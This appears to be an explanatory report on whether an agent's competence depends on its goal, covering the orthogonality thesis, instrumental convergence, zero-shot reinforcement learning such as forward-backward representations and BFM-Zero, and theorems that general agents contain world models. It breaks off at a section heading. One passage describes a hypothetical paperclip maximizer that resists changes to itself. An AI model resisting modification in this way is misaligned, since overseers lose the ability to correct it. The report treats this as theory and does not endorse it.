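# Does competence depend on the goal? Shared world models and shared subgoals in capable agents

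## What does it mean to say that competence does not depend on the goal?

In philosophy and the theory of artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about some outcomes and not others. A long-running question is how far an agent's ability depends on its goal. A machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and one whose goal is to find cures for diseases must both predict how materials, markets and people behave, and both need energy, equipment and money. Some writers conclude that most of what makes an agent capable is the same whatever its goal, so agents with very different goals could be about equally good at achieving them.

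Whether competence depends on the goal matters for forecasts about advanced AI. If a petty or bizarre goal made an agent much less capable, high capability would be some evidence that an agent's goal was sensible. If such a goal made little difference to capability, observers would have to find out the goal in some other way.

### Basic terms

Suppose a woman drives across town to a hospital to see a friend. Seeing the friend is her final goal, or objective, which she wants for its own sake. On the way she stops for fuel. Filling the tank is an instrumental subgoal, something an agent pursues only because it helps with the final goal. She also knows what the brake does, which streets are one-way and that traffic gets heavier at five o'clock. This is her world model, the explicit or implicit knowledge she uses to predict what follows from each action in each situation. Her planner is the process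 that uses the world model to find actions that score well on her goal, in this case a good route. Her efficiency, or competence, is how well she achieves her goal for a given amount of data, computation and resources. A driver who arrives sooner, on less fuel and after fewer lessons, is more efficient.

If the driver's destination changes to a football ground, she needs a new address and perhaps a different place to park, but her steering, map and full tank are as useful as before. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two AI researchers, use the same comparison in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They note that one can teach people to drive regardless of where they want to go.

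### The orthogonality thesis, weak and strong

The underlying idea is usually called the orthogonality thesis, a name the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012). It holds that an agent could in principle combine almost any degree of intelligence with almost any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, and Bostrom pictures intelligence and motivation as the two axes of a graph, with a possible agent at nearly every point. One such agent could be brilliant and aim only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Intelligence here means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", and the ends need not be reasonable. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated motivations, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

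Bostrom's thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and it leaves open whether some are harder to achieve than others. Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* distinguishes a weak form from a strong one. Both rely on the idea of a tractable goal, one that an agent can work out how to achieve with a feasible amount of computation. The weak form holds that since making paperclips is tractable, some possible agent pursues that goal. The strong form adds that this agent need not be twisted, inefficient or blind to facts about itself, because "the agent is as tractable as the goal." This means that an agent pursuing a goal involves no difficulty beyond that of working out how to achieve it.

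Yudkowsky's strong form of orthogonality requires only that some agent design suits each goal, not that every design does. AIXI-tl, a theoretical design, can only care about functions of its own sensory input, such as a reward signal, and would be hard to adapt to the goal of creating large diamonds. If an agent had to spend extra effort to keep wanting paperclips, or to build successors that want them, that would be evidence against the strong form, because Yudkowsky counts only the work of finding external actions as part of a goal's difficulty.

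### Paid paperclips and science "for now"

One of Yudkowsky's arguments for the strong form begins with aliens who credibly offer people a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have to work out how many paperclips a given plan would yield, and how to find a plan with a high yield. Neither task would give them any special intellectual trouble. They would also keep harvesting food, since they would see that they need to eat to go on making paperclips. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would ask the same questions, and the answers would be the same and take the same work to find. Yudkowsky concludes that such an agent can be at least as good at making paperclips as one that wants the payment.

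Yudkowsky and Soares repeat the argument in *Orthogonality*, another page of their supplement, using tiny titanium cubes as the example. They argue that for any mind that could work out how to make the cubes for a large enough payment, there is a possible mind with "those calculations hooked right into the action system". In their everyday example, you might learn carpentry because you need a table, while your neighbor learns it for pleasure.

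This is a good argument about minds that already have their skills, but it is weaker on how they acquired them. People learned to work metal over thousands of years, for pots and plows and swords, and anyone who took up the aliens' offer would inherit that knowledge. An agent that had only ever wanted paperclips might never have learned as much.

Yudkowsky replies that a paperclip maximizer (an agent whose only final goal is more paperclips) can have reason to do science without valuing knowledge for its own sake. It only has to understand that certain kinds of investigation will later help it make paperclips. The objector expects the agent to ignore electromagnetism because it has no curiosity and wants only to look at paperclips, so more curious rivals would overtake it. But the objector is then claiming to know a better policy for making paperclips than the agent does. An agent that estimates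 consequences at least as well as the objector would see the same advantage and choose to "Do science research (for now)".

Soares develops the point in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*. To gain knowledge, an AI probably has to notice what surprises it and investigate until it can explain it. Humans do this because they feel curious, and many also value curiosity as an end, but Soares argues that the behavior requires neither. Survival works the same way in his account. A machine fetching coffee can reject plans that take it in front of a truck simply because it couldn't fetch the coffee if it were wrecked. One reader objected that a superintelligent planner could reason its way to curious behavior, but that something has to get it to that level first, and a built-in drive to explore is a very effective way to learn. This objection has force because the science-for-now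 argument presupposes an agent that can already judge what research is worth, which a beginner cannot do well.

The argument needs another premise. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a fuller draft of Yudkowsky's page on an explanatory website, acknowledges that an efficient agent has to decide which experiments to run and which questions deserve computing time. Facts alone do not determine these choices, so the agent must rank the options by how useful they are for its goal. A paperclip maximizer will do good general science only if that helps it make paperclips. The draft therefore adds convergent subgoals, which are instrumental subgoals that help with a very wide range of final goals.

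*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a critical essay from April 2026, accepts that an agent can do science without valuing it for its own sake, but denies that this makes the agent as competitive as its rivals. It argues that as a paperclip maximizer's understanding of physics deepens, it has to keep translating between that understanding and a human-scale notion of bent wire, and to resist changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. According to the essay, agents that value intelligence and power directly would not have this burden, and so might win in a hard enough competition. The essay doesn't estimate how large the burden is, and a translation that took only a millionth of an agent's computing power would matter very little.

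### Armstrong on efficiency, excluded goals and oracles

Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence*, written while he was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, is the most detailed defense of Bostrom's thesis among these works. Armstrong thinks the word "intelligence" has too many connotations and prefers "efficiency", by which he means the ability to solve problems effectively with limited knowledge and resources. An agent is efficient if it achieves its goals in varied situations, whatever goes on inside it. The choice of word affects how plausible the opposing view sounds. It seems reasonable that all rational beings of human design would share a morality, but ridiculous that all "superefficient algorithms" of human design would carry out the same task.

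Armstrong concedes that the thesis is false taken literally, and excludes two groups of goals. The first is goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. An agent that wants to be much less efficient will not stay efficient, and it is hard to see how it could have become efficient in the first place. The same is true of an agent that wants to impress people who want it to be less efficient. The second is goals so complex that they cripple the agent, such as a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to write down or twenty years to consult. The thesis still covers impossible goals, because an agent can be highly intelligent while trying and failing to disprove a basic law of logic.

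Several of Armstrong's arguments resemble the one about paid paperclips. For example, a gun to the head can make a person work hard at almost anything without changing their level of ability. His argument from oracles instead separates knowledge from wanting altogether. An oracle is a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world, including what would follow from a given decision. Suppose someone connects an oracle to an AI of human ability that has some goal G. The lesser AI asks what each available action would lead to, then takes the one that does most for G. Together they form a superintelligent agent with goal G. The oracle's answers would be the same for any other G, so anyone who denies the orthogonality thesis must also hold that nobody can build an oracle. Armstrong finds this hard to believe, since every superintelligence must be able to predict the consequences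 of its own actions.

The oracle example shows clearly how one body of knowledge could serve any goal. It is weaker support for the claim that every goal would be equally easy to pursue, because the lesser AI has to think of the actions it asks about, and for some goals the good plans may be rare and hard to guess. In practice, prediction also involves goals. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, good predictions about the physical world can require experiments, and somebody or something has to decide which experiments to run.

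### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The existence claim is that agents with almost any goal are possible. Armstrong's restricted thesis is a claim of this kind, and theory easily supports it. AIXI, an idealized agent that no computer could run, would pursue any reward signal plugged into it. But AIXI doesn't show what a real machine could do with limited resources. A reader of the Arbital page asked whether "arbitrarily powerful" agents included a dumb search on an enormous computer or also had to be efficient. The reader thought near-certainty about the claim was "clearly crazy" if the agents had to be efficient.

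The equal-efficiency claim is that agents with different goals can achieve them about equally well given the same data, computation and resources. The shared-competence claim is that they can do so because most of the competence they need is the same. Equal efficiency could also arise without shared competence, for example if surgery and law each took ten years to learn but had no skills in common. From here on, this report discusses the shared-competence claim.

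The simplest argument that competence does not depend on the goal is that all agents have the same world to predict. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that two minds with the same starting information will tend toward the same predictions as they improve, because both can test their predictions against reality, while no such test determines which goal to pursue. They add that real AI systems do not have separate modules for predicting the world and steering toward a goal. Other works question whether goals and knowledge can be separated even roughly. These include *Orthogonality is expensive*, an essay on how machine learning builds agents, and *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), which ties what an organism learns to what it needs.

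### Counting the cost of a goal

A simple sum makes the shared-competence claim more exact. Let C(g) be the cost of pursuing goal g to some fixed standard of success:

C(g) = K + M + s(g)

K is what it takes to acquire shared knowledge, the part of the world model that agents need whatever their goals. M is what it takes to acquire shared means, such as energy, money and tools. In an example from Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, makers of paperclips and makers of diamonds would both want to transport matter and energy efficiently. The last term, s(g), covers goal-specific knowledge, representations and effort, which serve one goal and few others.

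Suppose, purely for illustration, that K = 70 and M = 25. The total is then 100 for a goal with s = 5 and 105 for a goal with s = 10, so doubling the goal-specific part raises the total by only 5 percent. But a goal with s = 200 has a total of 295, nearly three times the total for s = 5. The result depends on both the size and the spread of s. If s were 200 for every goal, all goals would have the same total, but less than a third of it would be shared, as with the surgeon and the lawyer. The shared-competence claim therefore requires s to be small relative to K + M for most goals.

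Strong orthogonality alone does not establish the shared-competence claim. Yudkowsky compares two agents with the same goal, one that wants paperclips and one that wants the payment, and argues that wanting the paperclips themselves adds no further term to the sum. The shared-competence claim compares agents with different goals, so strong orthogonality could be true even if s(g) varied a thousandfold from goal to goal.

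Yudkowsky gives an extreme example of an intractable goal, in which an agent wants the SHA-512 value of the quantum state of the universe to be zero as often as possible. SHA-512 is a standard procedure that turns any data into a string of 512 binary digits, and even the smallest change in the data scrambles the result. Yudkowsky writes that people could not figure out how to achieve this goal even if aliens offered to pay them for it. A paperclip maker can tell that iron ore is a step toward steel and steel a step toward wire. With the SHA-512 goal, no state of the world is recognizably closer to success than any other, so an excellent knowledge of physics and a vast fortune would hardly help. The example is consistent with strong orthogonality, since the agent is exactly as intractable as its goal. But it contradicts the idea that efficiency varies little across goals, because s(g) is far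 larger than everything else.

For this reason the claim covers only tractable goals about the physical world. It excludes goals about the agent's own thinking, like those that Armstrong sets aside, and purely abstract goals, such as proving a theorem, for which much of K might be useless. It also excludes the SHA-512 goal, which concerns the physical world but is not tractable. A tractable goal need not have a small s, since requiring that would make the claim true by definition. A goal with s = 200 is difficult but achievable, and if many ordinary goals were like that, the claim would be false.

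## How can one world model serve many goals?

The shared-competence claim requires s(g), the goal-specific part of the cost, to be small for most goals. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect numerical rewards, has a precise way of separating that part from the rest. Researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which includes a set of states the world can be in and a set of actions. It also includes transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after each action, and a discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the present state and action.

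The goal is specified separately from the world model, as a reward function that scores states or actions. Removing the reward function leaves a reward-free decision process, which still describes everything that can follow from each action. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) makes the same separation, giving each environment its own transition probabilities and each task its own reward function. A kitchen would then have the same transition probabilities whether the task was cooking or cleaning.

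The separation between world model and goal is partly a matter of definition, because whoever chooses the states decides which differences the model includes. A model that represents a mine as a single state can't be used to pursue a goal about one seam of ore.

### A junction with two roads

For example, suppose an agent at a junction can choose "left", which leads to a workshop, or "right", which leads to a mine. Each try succeeds with probability 0.9 for left and 0.5 for right. After a failed try the agent is back at the junction, and the trip ends when it reaches the workshop or the mine. The discount factor is 0.9, so a payoff of 1 is worth 1 if the first try succeeds, 0.9 if the second does and 0.81 if the third does.

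Let V be the value of sticking to a road that succeeds with probability p and pays 1 on arrival. With probability p the agent collects 1 at once. Otherwise it faces the same prospect one step later, which is worth 0.9V. So

V = p + 0.9(1 − p)V, which gives V = p / (1 − 0.9(1 − p))

The agent can expect 0.9/0.91, or 0.989, discounted arrivals on the left road and 0.5/0.55, or 0.909, on the right road.

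If only the workshop pays, the agent should go left. If the workshop still pays 1 but the mine pays 2, the right road is worth 2 × 0.909 = 1.818, and the agent should go right. The better choice switches from left to right when the mine pays about 1.09. The agent needs no new data about the roads to change its choice, since only the payoffs have changed. In the sum C(g) = K + M + s(g), the road probabilities are part of K, the shared knowledge, and the payoffs are part of s(g).

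When goals share only a world model, the agent must still plan separately for each new reward function. Somebody had to work out 0.989 and 0.909 from the probabilities, and in a large world that kind of planning can take a lot of computation. Value iteration, a standard planning method, improves its estimates in rounds, and each round takes a number of steps proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. With ten actions and a million states, that is about ten trillion steps per round.

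### Storing predictions instead of replanning

One remedy is to do some of the planning in advance. In *Predictive representations*, Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024) distinguish a predictive model from a predictive representation. With enough computing time, an agent can run a predictive model forward to answer almost any question about the future. A predictive representation stores the answers to certain questions, so the agent can look those up quickly but can't use it to answer other questions accurately. The discounted arrivals at the junction are stored answers of this kind.

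The idea goes back to *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (Dayan, 1993), which argued that a learner should treat two states as similar if similar states tend to follow them. For a given policy, or rule for choosing an action in each state, Dayan's successor representation describes each state by how much time the agent can expect to spend in every other state, with later visits counting less. To find a state's value, the agent multiplies the expected visits to each future state by the reward there and adds up the results. When the rewards change, the agent reuses the same expected visits to calculate the new values.

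A table with an entry for every pair of states soon becomes too large. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) therefore counts features instead of states. A feature is any measurable aspect of a step that might matter to a goal. In the junction example, one feature could equal 1 when the agent arrives at the workshop and 0 otherwise, and a second could do the same for the mine. A policy's successor features are the expected discounted totals of each feature when the agent follows that policy. A goal is a list of weights, one per feature, and the policy's value for that goal is the sum of its successor features, each multiplied by its weight.

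| Policy | Expected future features (workshop, mine) | Value with weights (1, 0) | Value with weights (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | (0.989, 0) | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Always right | (0, 0.909) | 0 | 1.818 |

Barreto and colleagues give the example of a producer whose production line is stable but whose prices vary a lot. A new price list is a new set of weights. Similarly, as an animal gets hungry or thirsty, food and water stay where they are but their importance to the animal changes.

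Successor features describe one policy at a time, however, and a new goal may call for a policy the agent has never evaluated. Barreto and colleagues therefore keep a library of policies, each with its successor features. Given a new goal, the agent computes what each action would be worth under each stored policy and takes the action with the highest value. They prove that this method does at least as well as every policy in the library, apart from a penalty for errors in the value estimates. If no estimate is off by more than ε, the penalty is at most 2ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, that limit is 20ε, so small errors can add up. The guarantee is also weak if no policy in the library does well on the new goal, although a second theorem supports the expectation that an agent will do well on tasks similar to those it has learned.

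### Training without a reward

In the junction example, a person chose the features. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, found a way to learn them along with a family of policies. Their method is a form of zero-shot reinforcement learning, which Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, define as producing a good policy for a new reward function without further training, explicit planning or much computation. Researchers often call the resulting systems behavioral foundation models, by analogy with the general-purpose models behind chatbots.

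Touati and Ollivier's forward-backward representation consists of two learned functions, F and B, that each output a list of d numbers. F summarizes where the agent will go if it takes a given action in its present state and then pursues a goal with the code z, which is also a list of d numbers. B summarizes how the agent can reach a given state. The dot product of F and B approximates the agent's discounted visits to that state, relative to how common the state is in the training data.

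Training uses a record of states, actions and next states, without task rewards. The algorithm draws a random code z, which represents an unspecified goal. The policy for that code takes the action with the largest product of F and z. The algorithm then adjusts F and B to make the visits they predict from now on match any visit happening now plus the discounted visits they predict from the next state. The formula for V at the junction uses the same reasoning. After many repetitions with different codes, F and B describe a family of policies, one for each z.

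A user gives the trained agent a goal by supplying a reward function. The algorithm takes a sample of recorded states, multiplies each state's B by the reward there, and averages the results. This average is the code z for the goal, and the agent follows the matching policy. If the goal is to reach one particular place, z is that place's B, and the user can subtract the B of any place the agent should avoid. The method works because a policy's value is its expected visits times the rewards. Since F times B gives the visits, F times z gives the value, and the agent chooses the actions that maximize this product. Touati and Ollivier prove that with perfect training the policy would be optimal for any bounded reward function.

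The experiments used two mazes, a simulated robot arm and the video game Ms. Pacman, where the agent had to reach any of 148 positions without being caught. With a large enough d, the method matched algorithms built specifically for reaching targets and needed no more experience. The same trained agent could also reach a target while avoiding forbidden places, or go to the nearer of two targets. The specialized algorithms could not take on such tasks after training.

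Zero-shot agents practice many random goals during training, which Di Ventura and colleagues call "pseudo reward-free" learning. The agents therefore reuse the planning done during training, as well as their knowledge of the world, across goals. This practice requires broad experience of the environment, but Jeen (2024) points out in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* that real-world datasets tend to be small and homogeneous.

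The last step also assumes that somebody can score the recorded states, which is impossible if the agent can discover the reward only by acting, as when it comes from a user's reactions or electricity prices. Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, propose that the agent try codes that it expects to earn a high reward or that lead it to features whose reward is still uncertain. They have tested this only in a simple grid of 81 squares. The work of finding out what the goal is counts toward s(g), and a good world model reduces that work but doesn't eliminate it.

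### One model for a humanoid robot

*BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) applied the forward-backward method to the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 controllable joints. The researchers trained the model in simulation, varying masses, friction and other physical properties so that it would also work on real hardware. They used no task rewards, but penalties discouraged unsafe movements, such as pushing a joint to its limit, and another part of the training favored movements that resembled 40 long recordings of human motion.

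All the tests on the real robot used this one model without retraining:

- Given a recorded movement, the robot followed it, including walking styles, dances, fighting moves and sports.
- Given a target pose, it moved smoothly into that pose, or came close when the pose was physically impossible.
- Given a reward for speed, wrist height or pelvis height, it walked, raised its arms, sat or crouched. When the researchers added two rewards together, it walked backward with its arms raised.

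The robot also kept its balance when people kicked or pushed it, and it stood up after they pulled it to the ground. When the researchers attached a 4-kilogram weight to its torso, its attempt to stand on one leg failed within five seconds. They then searched for a better code z without changing the model, and the robot balanced for more than 15 seconds.

The tests on the real robot were mostly demonstrations, but Li and colleagues also measured performance in simulation. They compared BFM-Zero with an idealized version that had full information about the robot's state and did not face varying physics. BFM-Zero was about 2 percent worse at following movements, 11 percent worse at reaching poses and 26 percent worse at maximizing rewards, so it was least reliable when goals were stated in the most open-ended way. They attribute part of the gap to reward functions that give reward in only a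 few states, where a small mistake can lose much of the reward.

BFM-Zero is good evidence that the same learned knowledge can serve many goals within a limited range. Every goal was a way of moving the same robot, and Li and colleagues note that the range of behavior depends on the motions used in training. The preference for safe, humanlike movement also applied to every task, so the robot was never maximizing only the reward it was given.

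A model of this kind can also fail when the world changes, even if the goal does not. Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, used a grid world where each square has its own reward and the layout of the squares can change. Behavioral foundation models adapted to new rewards in a fixed layout, but their performance collapsed when training covered several layouts. An agent that cannot tell which layout it is in learns a compromise between them that suits none.

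Grigsby and colleagues found a milder form of the problem on a G1 humanoid that had to follow recorded movements under varying wind and gravity. In conditions like those in training, the tracking error was 117.2 for a model trained without these disturbances and 132.7 for one trained with them. Adding a component that inferred the current physics from recent experience reduced the second model's error to 121.5. In unfamiliar conditions, the error was 194.7 for the model trained without disturbances, 151.6 for the one trained with them, and 145.9 when the component was added. An agent with any other goal would also need to know how strong the wind is, so this difficulty adds to K, not s(g).

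### Rewards that the features cannot express

Successor features give the right value only if the reward is a weighted sum of the features. The same restriction applies to learned features. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the chosen policy is optimal if some set of weights reproduces the reward exactly. Otherwise, the usual procedure is to use least squares to find the weights that fit the reward best on average, and accept the error.

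Suppose the agent is at the junction and the rewards are still 1 for the workshop and 2 for the mine, but each failed try now carries a penalty of 1.5. The agent can expect 0.110 discounted failures on the left road and 0.909 on the right. The true values are therefore 0.989 − 1.5 × 0.110 = 0.824 for left and 1.818 − 1.5 × 0.909 = 0.455 for right, so the agent should go left. But its two features record only arrivals, so both are zero on a failed try and no weights can represent the penalty. The best-fitting weights are still (1, 2), so the agent goes right and gets little more than half the value of going left.

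The missing information is in the transition probabilities. An agent that had kept them could calculate the expected failures and add a third feature, though it would need to do some new planning. The agent's choice of which predictions to store limits it here, while its model of the roads is as good as ever.

Compressing the features causes a different kind of error. Suppose the agent has a single feature that equals 1 on arrival at either place. If the reward is 1 at the workshop and 2 at the mine, and the data contain equal numbers of arrivals at each, the best weight is 1.5. The agent then values left at 1.484 and right at 1.364 and wrongly goes left. If the rewards are instead 1 at the workshop and −1 at the mine, the best weight is 0, and the agent is indifferent between a good outcome and a bad one. Touati and Ollivier acknowledge this limit in their method: "Any reward uncorrelated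 to B is treated as 0." In one of their mazes, an agent with d = 25 often stopped right next to its target because the short codes did not clearly distinguish neighboring positions.

A larger d reduces the blurring, but *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) shows that the representation can be exact for every reward only if d is at least the number of combinations of state and action. That number is six for the junction, which has three places and two actions, and infinite for a robot whose joints move continuously. With any smaller d, there are rewards for which the error in the predicted value is arbitrarily large. This is a worst-case result, and it does not show that such rewards are common among the goals people care about. Zheng and colleagues also tested a less ambitious method, which learns predictions for one fixed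 policy and then improves on that policy once for each new reward. Across ten simulated control domains, it scored 24 percent higher on average than the original forward-backward method.

An imperfect description of the reward does not always lead to bad behavior. If the penalty for each failed try at the junction were only 0.5, the agent would still ignore it, but the road on the right would be better anyway. Tu and colleagues prove that the loss is at most the largest error in the reward multiplied by the difference between the states the chosen policy visits and those the best policy visits. The loss is therefore zero if the two policies visit the same states, however wrong the reward is.

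They use this to improve how a trained model receives its goal. Least squares can fit the many ordinary states well but the few valuable ones badly. Their method starts from the least-squares weights and adjusts them so that high-reward states score above low-reward ones. Without changing the trained models, it improved results on 42 of 45 humanoid tasks and 18 of 20 other control tasks, all with rewards spread over many states. In one maze, a forward-backward model's success rate rose from 77.5 to 88.8 percent, but in another it fell from 51.5 to 45.7 percent. Some of the apparent lack of competence therefore came from a poor translation of the goal, and correcting it took very little computation.

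## Must an agent that can reach many goals have a world model?

A single learned model can serve many goals, as the humanoid robot showed, but an agent might not need one. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behavior can come from reacting to sensory input without representing the world. If that worked for a wide range of goals, the shared knowledge K in C(g) = K + M + s(g) would be optional.

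### The good regulator theorem

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, a 1970 paper by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, was an early attempt to prove that control requires a model. A regulator is anything that keeps a system in a desired condition, as a thermostat does with a room. The title overstates what they proved. They showed that if a regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible and has no needless randomness, it responds to each state of the system in one fixed way, and they counted this fixed response as a model. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, a 2021 essay by John Wentworth, points out that their proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so it doesn't have to infer it. The response could even be the same in every state.

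Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version of the theorem that covers every successful regulator. An observer can always interpret the regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently. This applies even to a doorstop, which an observer can interpret as always believing that the door is where it should be. Virgo and colleagues accept that this model is trivial. A theorem about agents that succeed at many goals can exclude the doorstop, because a doorstop does only one job.

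### Goals with many steps

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem of this kind in *General agents contain world models*. They assume that the environment is a reward-free decision process with a finite number of states and at least two actions, that the transition probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state and never chooses at random.

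The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or to take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these simple goals, called subgoals, to be completed in order. Its depth, n, is the number of subgoals. An either-or goal lets the agent choose between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a series of repairs on a faulty machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The better choice depends on how likely the repairs are to work.

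The failure rate, δ, is measured relative to the best possible policy. If that policy would achieve a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with δ = 0.1 achieves it with probability at least 0.72. The agent must meet this standard for every goal up to depth n, but it can be designed and trained in any way.

### Working out probabilities from choices

Richens and colleagues show that a questioner can work out the transition probabilities from such an agent's choices. Take the junction from the previous section, where each try at the right-hand road reaches the mine with probability 0.5, and suppose there is now a way back from the mine. A questioner who doesn't know this probability gives the agent the goal of reaching the mine either at most 4 times or more than 4 times in 10 tries at the road. The agent must commit to one option with its first action, going left for "at most 4" and right for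 "more than 4".

The chance of more than 4 successes is 0.623, so a perfect agent goes right. The questioner then raises the threshold to 5. The chance of at most 5 successes is also 0.623, so the agent now goes left. Its choice switches at 5 out of 10, so the questioner estimates the probability as 0.5. The questioner needs only the agent's first action and doesn't have to watch the 10 tries. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome produces a complete world model.

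An imperfect agent may switch at the wrong threshold, but only where the two options are close. With δ = 0.5, the agent in this example could switch at 4, 5 or 6, giving an estimate between 0.4 and 0.6. In general, if the true probability is p, the error is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this limit is about 0.11 at n = 50 and 0.03 at n = 500. Even an unreliable agent must know a lot if it can pursue very long goals. With δ = 0.9, the agent may succeed only a tenth as often as the best policy, but at n = 500 the limit is 0.10, slightly lower than for the δ = 0.1 agent at n = 50.

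### Agents that fail some goals completely

Few real agents would meet the same standard on every goal, so Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure on agents that did not. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They then trained agents on records of random behavior between 500 and 10,000 steps long, with ten agents for each length.

With goals up to a depth of 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. Raising the maximum depth to 600 reduced these errors only to 0.155 and 0.031. Most of the remaining error probably came from the agents' own mistakes, which deeper goals could not correct.

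All the agents failed some goals completely, so their worst-case δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still recovered fairly accurate models from the agents that did well on average. The error in these models fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the theorem, where n is the greatest goal depth an agent could handle with an average failure rate of 4 percent. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) has since proved that good average performance also requires a world model.

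The experiment is a good test of the procedure but a poor test of Brooks's view. The agents were designed to build a model from their experience and plan with it, so there was certainly a model for the procedure to find, even though it had access only to their choices.

### What a capable agent need not know

An agent that cares only about the next step can be perfect without revealing any transition probability. Suppose its goal at the junction is to be at the mine one step later. It should go right whether that road succeeds half the time or one time in twenty, because the left road never leads to the mine. Richens and colleagues prove that even the complete policy of a perfect agent of this kind puts no limits on any single transition probability. With longer goals, the agent may have to compare repeated successes with repeated failures, and the better option then depends on the probability.

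An agent that can reach longer goals may still know little about rare events. For p = 0.001, δ = 0.1 and n = 500, the limit on the error is 0.0021, more than twice the probability itself. Goals of this depth allow 249 tries, and the chance that the event happens in none of them is 78 percent. An agent that thought the event impossible would therefore choose "never" over "at least once", as a perfectly informed agent would. To guarantee an estimate within 10 percent of the true value, the formula requires a depth of about 220 when p = 0.5 and about 220,000 when p = 0.001.

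This matters for the shared-competence claim because goals differ in how much they depend on rare events. A one-in-a-thousand flood matters little to most agents in a valley, but it could matter more than anything else to an agent whose goal is to keep the dam standing. If broad competence does not include knowledge of such floods, the work of acquiring it belongs in s(g).

An agent can also lack knowledge of causes. If smoke and fire always appear in the same step, the agent can predict both without knowing which causes the other. It would need to know this if someone brought in a smoke machine, which makes smoke without fire. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to a new goal.

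### Randomized agents and hidden states

The theorem assumes an agent that never randomizes and fully observes its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions but gives a weaker result. For randomized agents, δ must be below 0.5, because an agent that settled every either-or goal by tossing a coin would succeed at least half as often as the best policy, yet its choices would reveal nothing about the environment. The error limits are also looser. For p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the limit is about 0.19 at depth 51 and 0.05 at depth 501, compared with 0.11 and 0.03 for agents that do not randomize.

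Cifuentes proves that the same limits hold when the agent sees only part of the state, or even when every state looks the same to it. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the goals still refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without noticing. There is also no time limit, so after its first action the agent can wander at random until it has made all the required tries. It only needs to know which option is likelier. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, an agent to which every state looked the same could perform perfectly while knowing nothing about the transitions. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for slowness might make the result false.

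In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav recover a more modest model, which predicts the agent's observations. They assume that the questioner can reset the environment and probe the agent repeatedly.

Cifuentes also shows that the agent doesn't need to handle goals as complex as those in the original proof. The either-or goal about 10 tries covers 1,024 possible sequences of success and failure. Cifuentes uses goals with only two sequences, such as three successes in a row or five failures in a row. For agents that do not randomize, these goals are enough to recover the probabilities, and the error shrinks faster with depth than in the original proof.

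### Knowledge in pieces

In both proofs, the goals that reveal a transition are about that transition. An agent could do well on the goals for one road and badly on those for another, and its choices would then reveal an accurate model of the first road only. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Models in Pieces* that real agents are like this. They prove that no failure rate below 1 can hold at every depth for an imperfect agent that chooses by its present state alone. For example, if such an agent succeeds at a task 99 percent as often as the best policy, it succeeds at most 37 percent as often as the best policy when the goal is to do the task 100 times in a row, returning to the start each time. This result is consistent with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which covers goals only up to a fixed depth.

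Lu and colleagues developed a test that identifies the transitions for which an agent's choices match the true probabilities. The tester must already know those probabilities. In a maze of 625 squares, they placed a key and a door at transitions that passed the test, and a pen and paper at transitions that failed. The agent took nearly the best route to the key and the door, but often got stuck in loops on the way to the pen and paper. The result shows that an agent can look competent on one task while its model is poor elsewhere, so two agents that were each competent in a different part of the maze might share very little knowledge. The researchers chose the locations to produce a contrast, so the result does not show how uneven an agent's knowledge usually is.

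### From many goals to one

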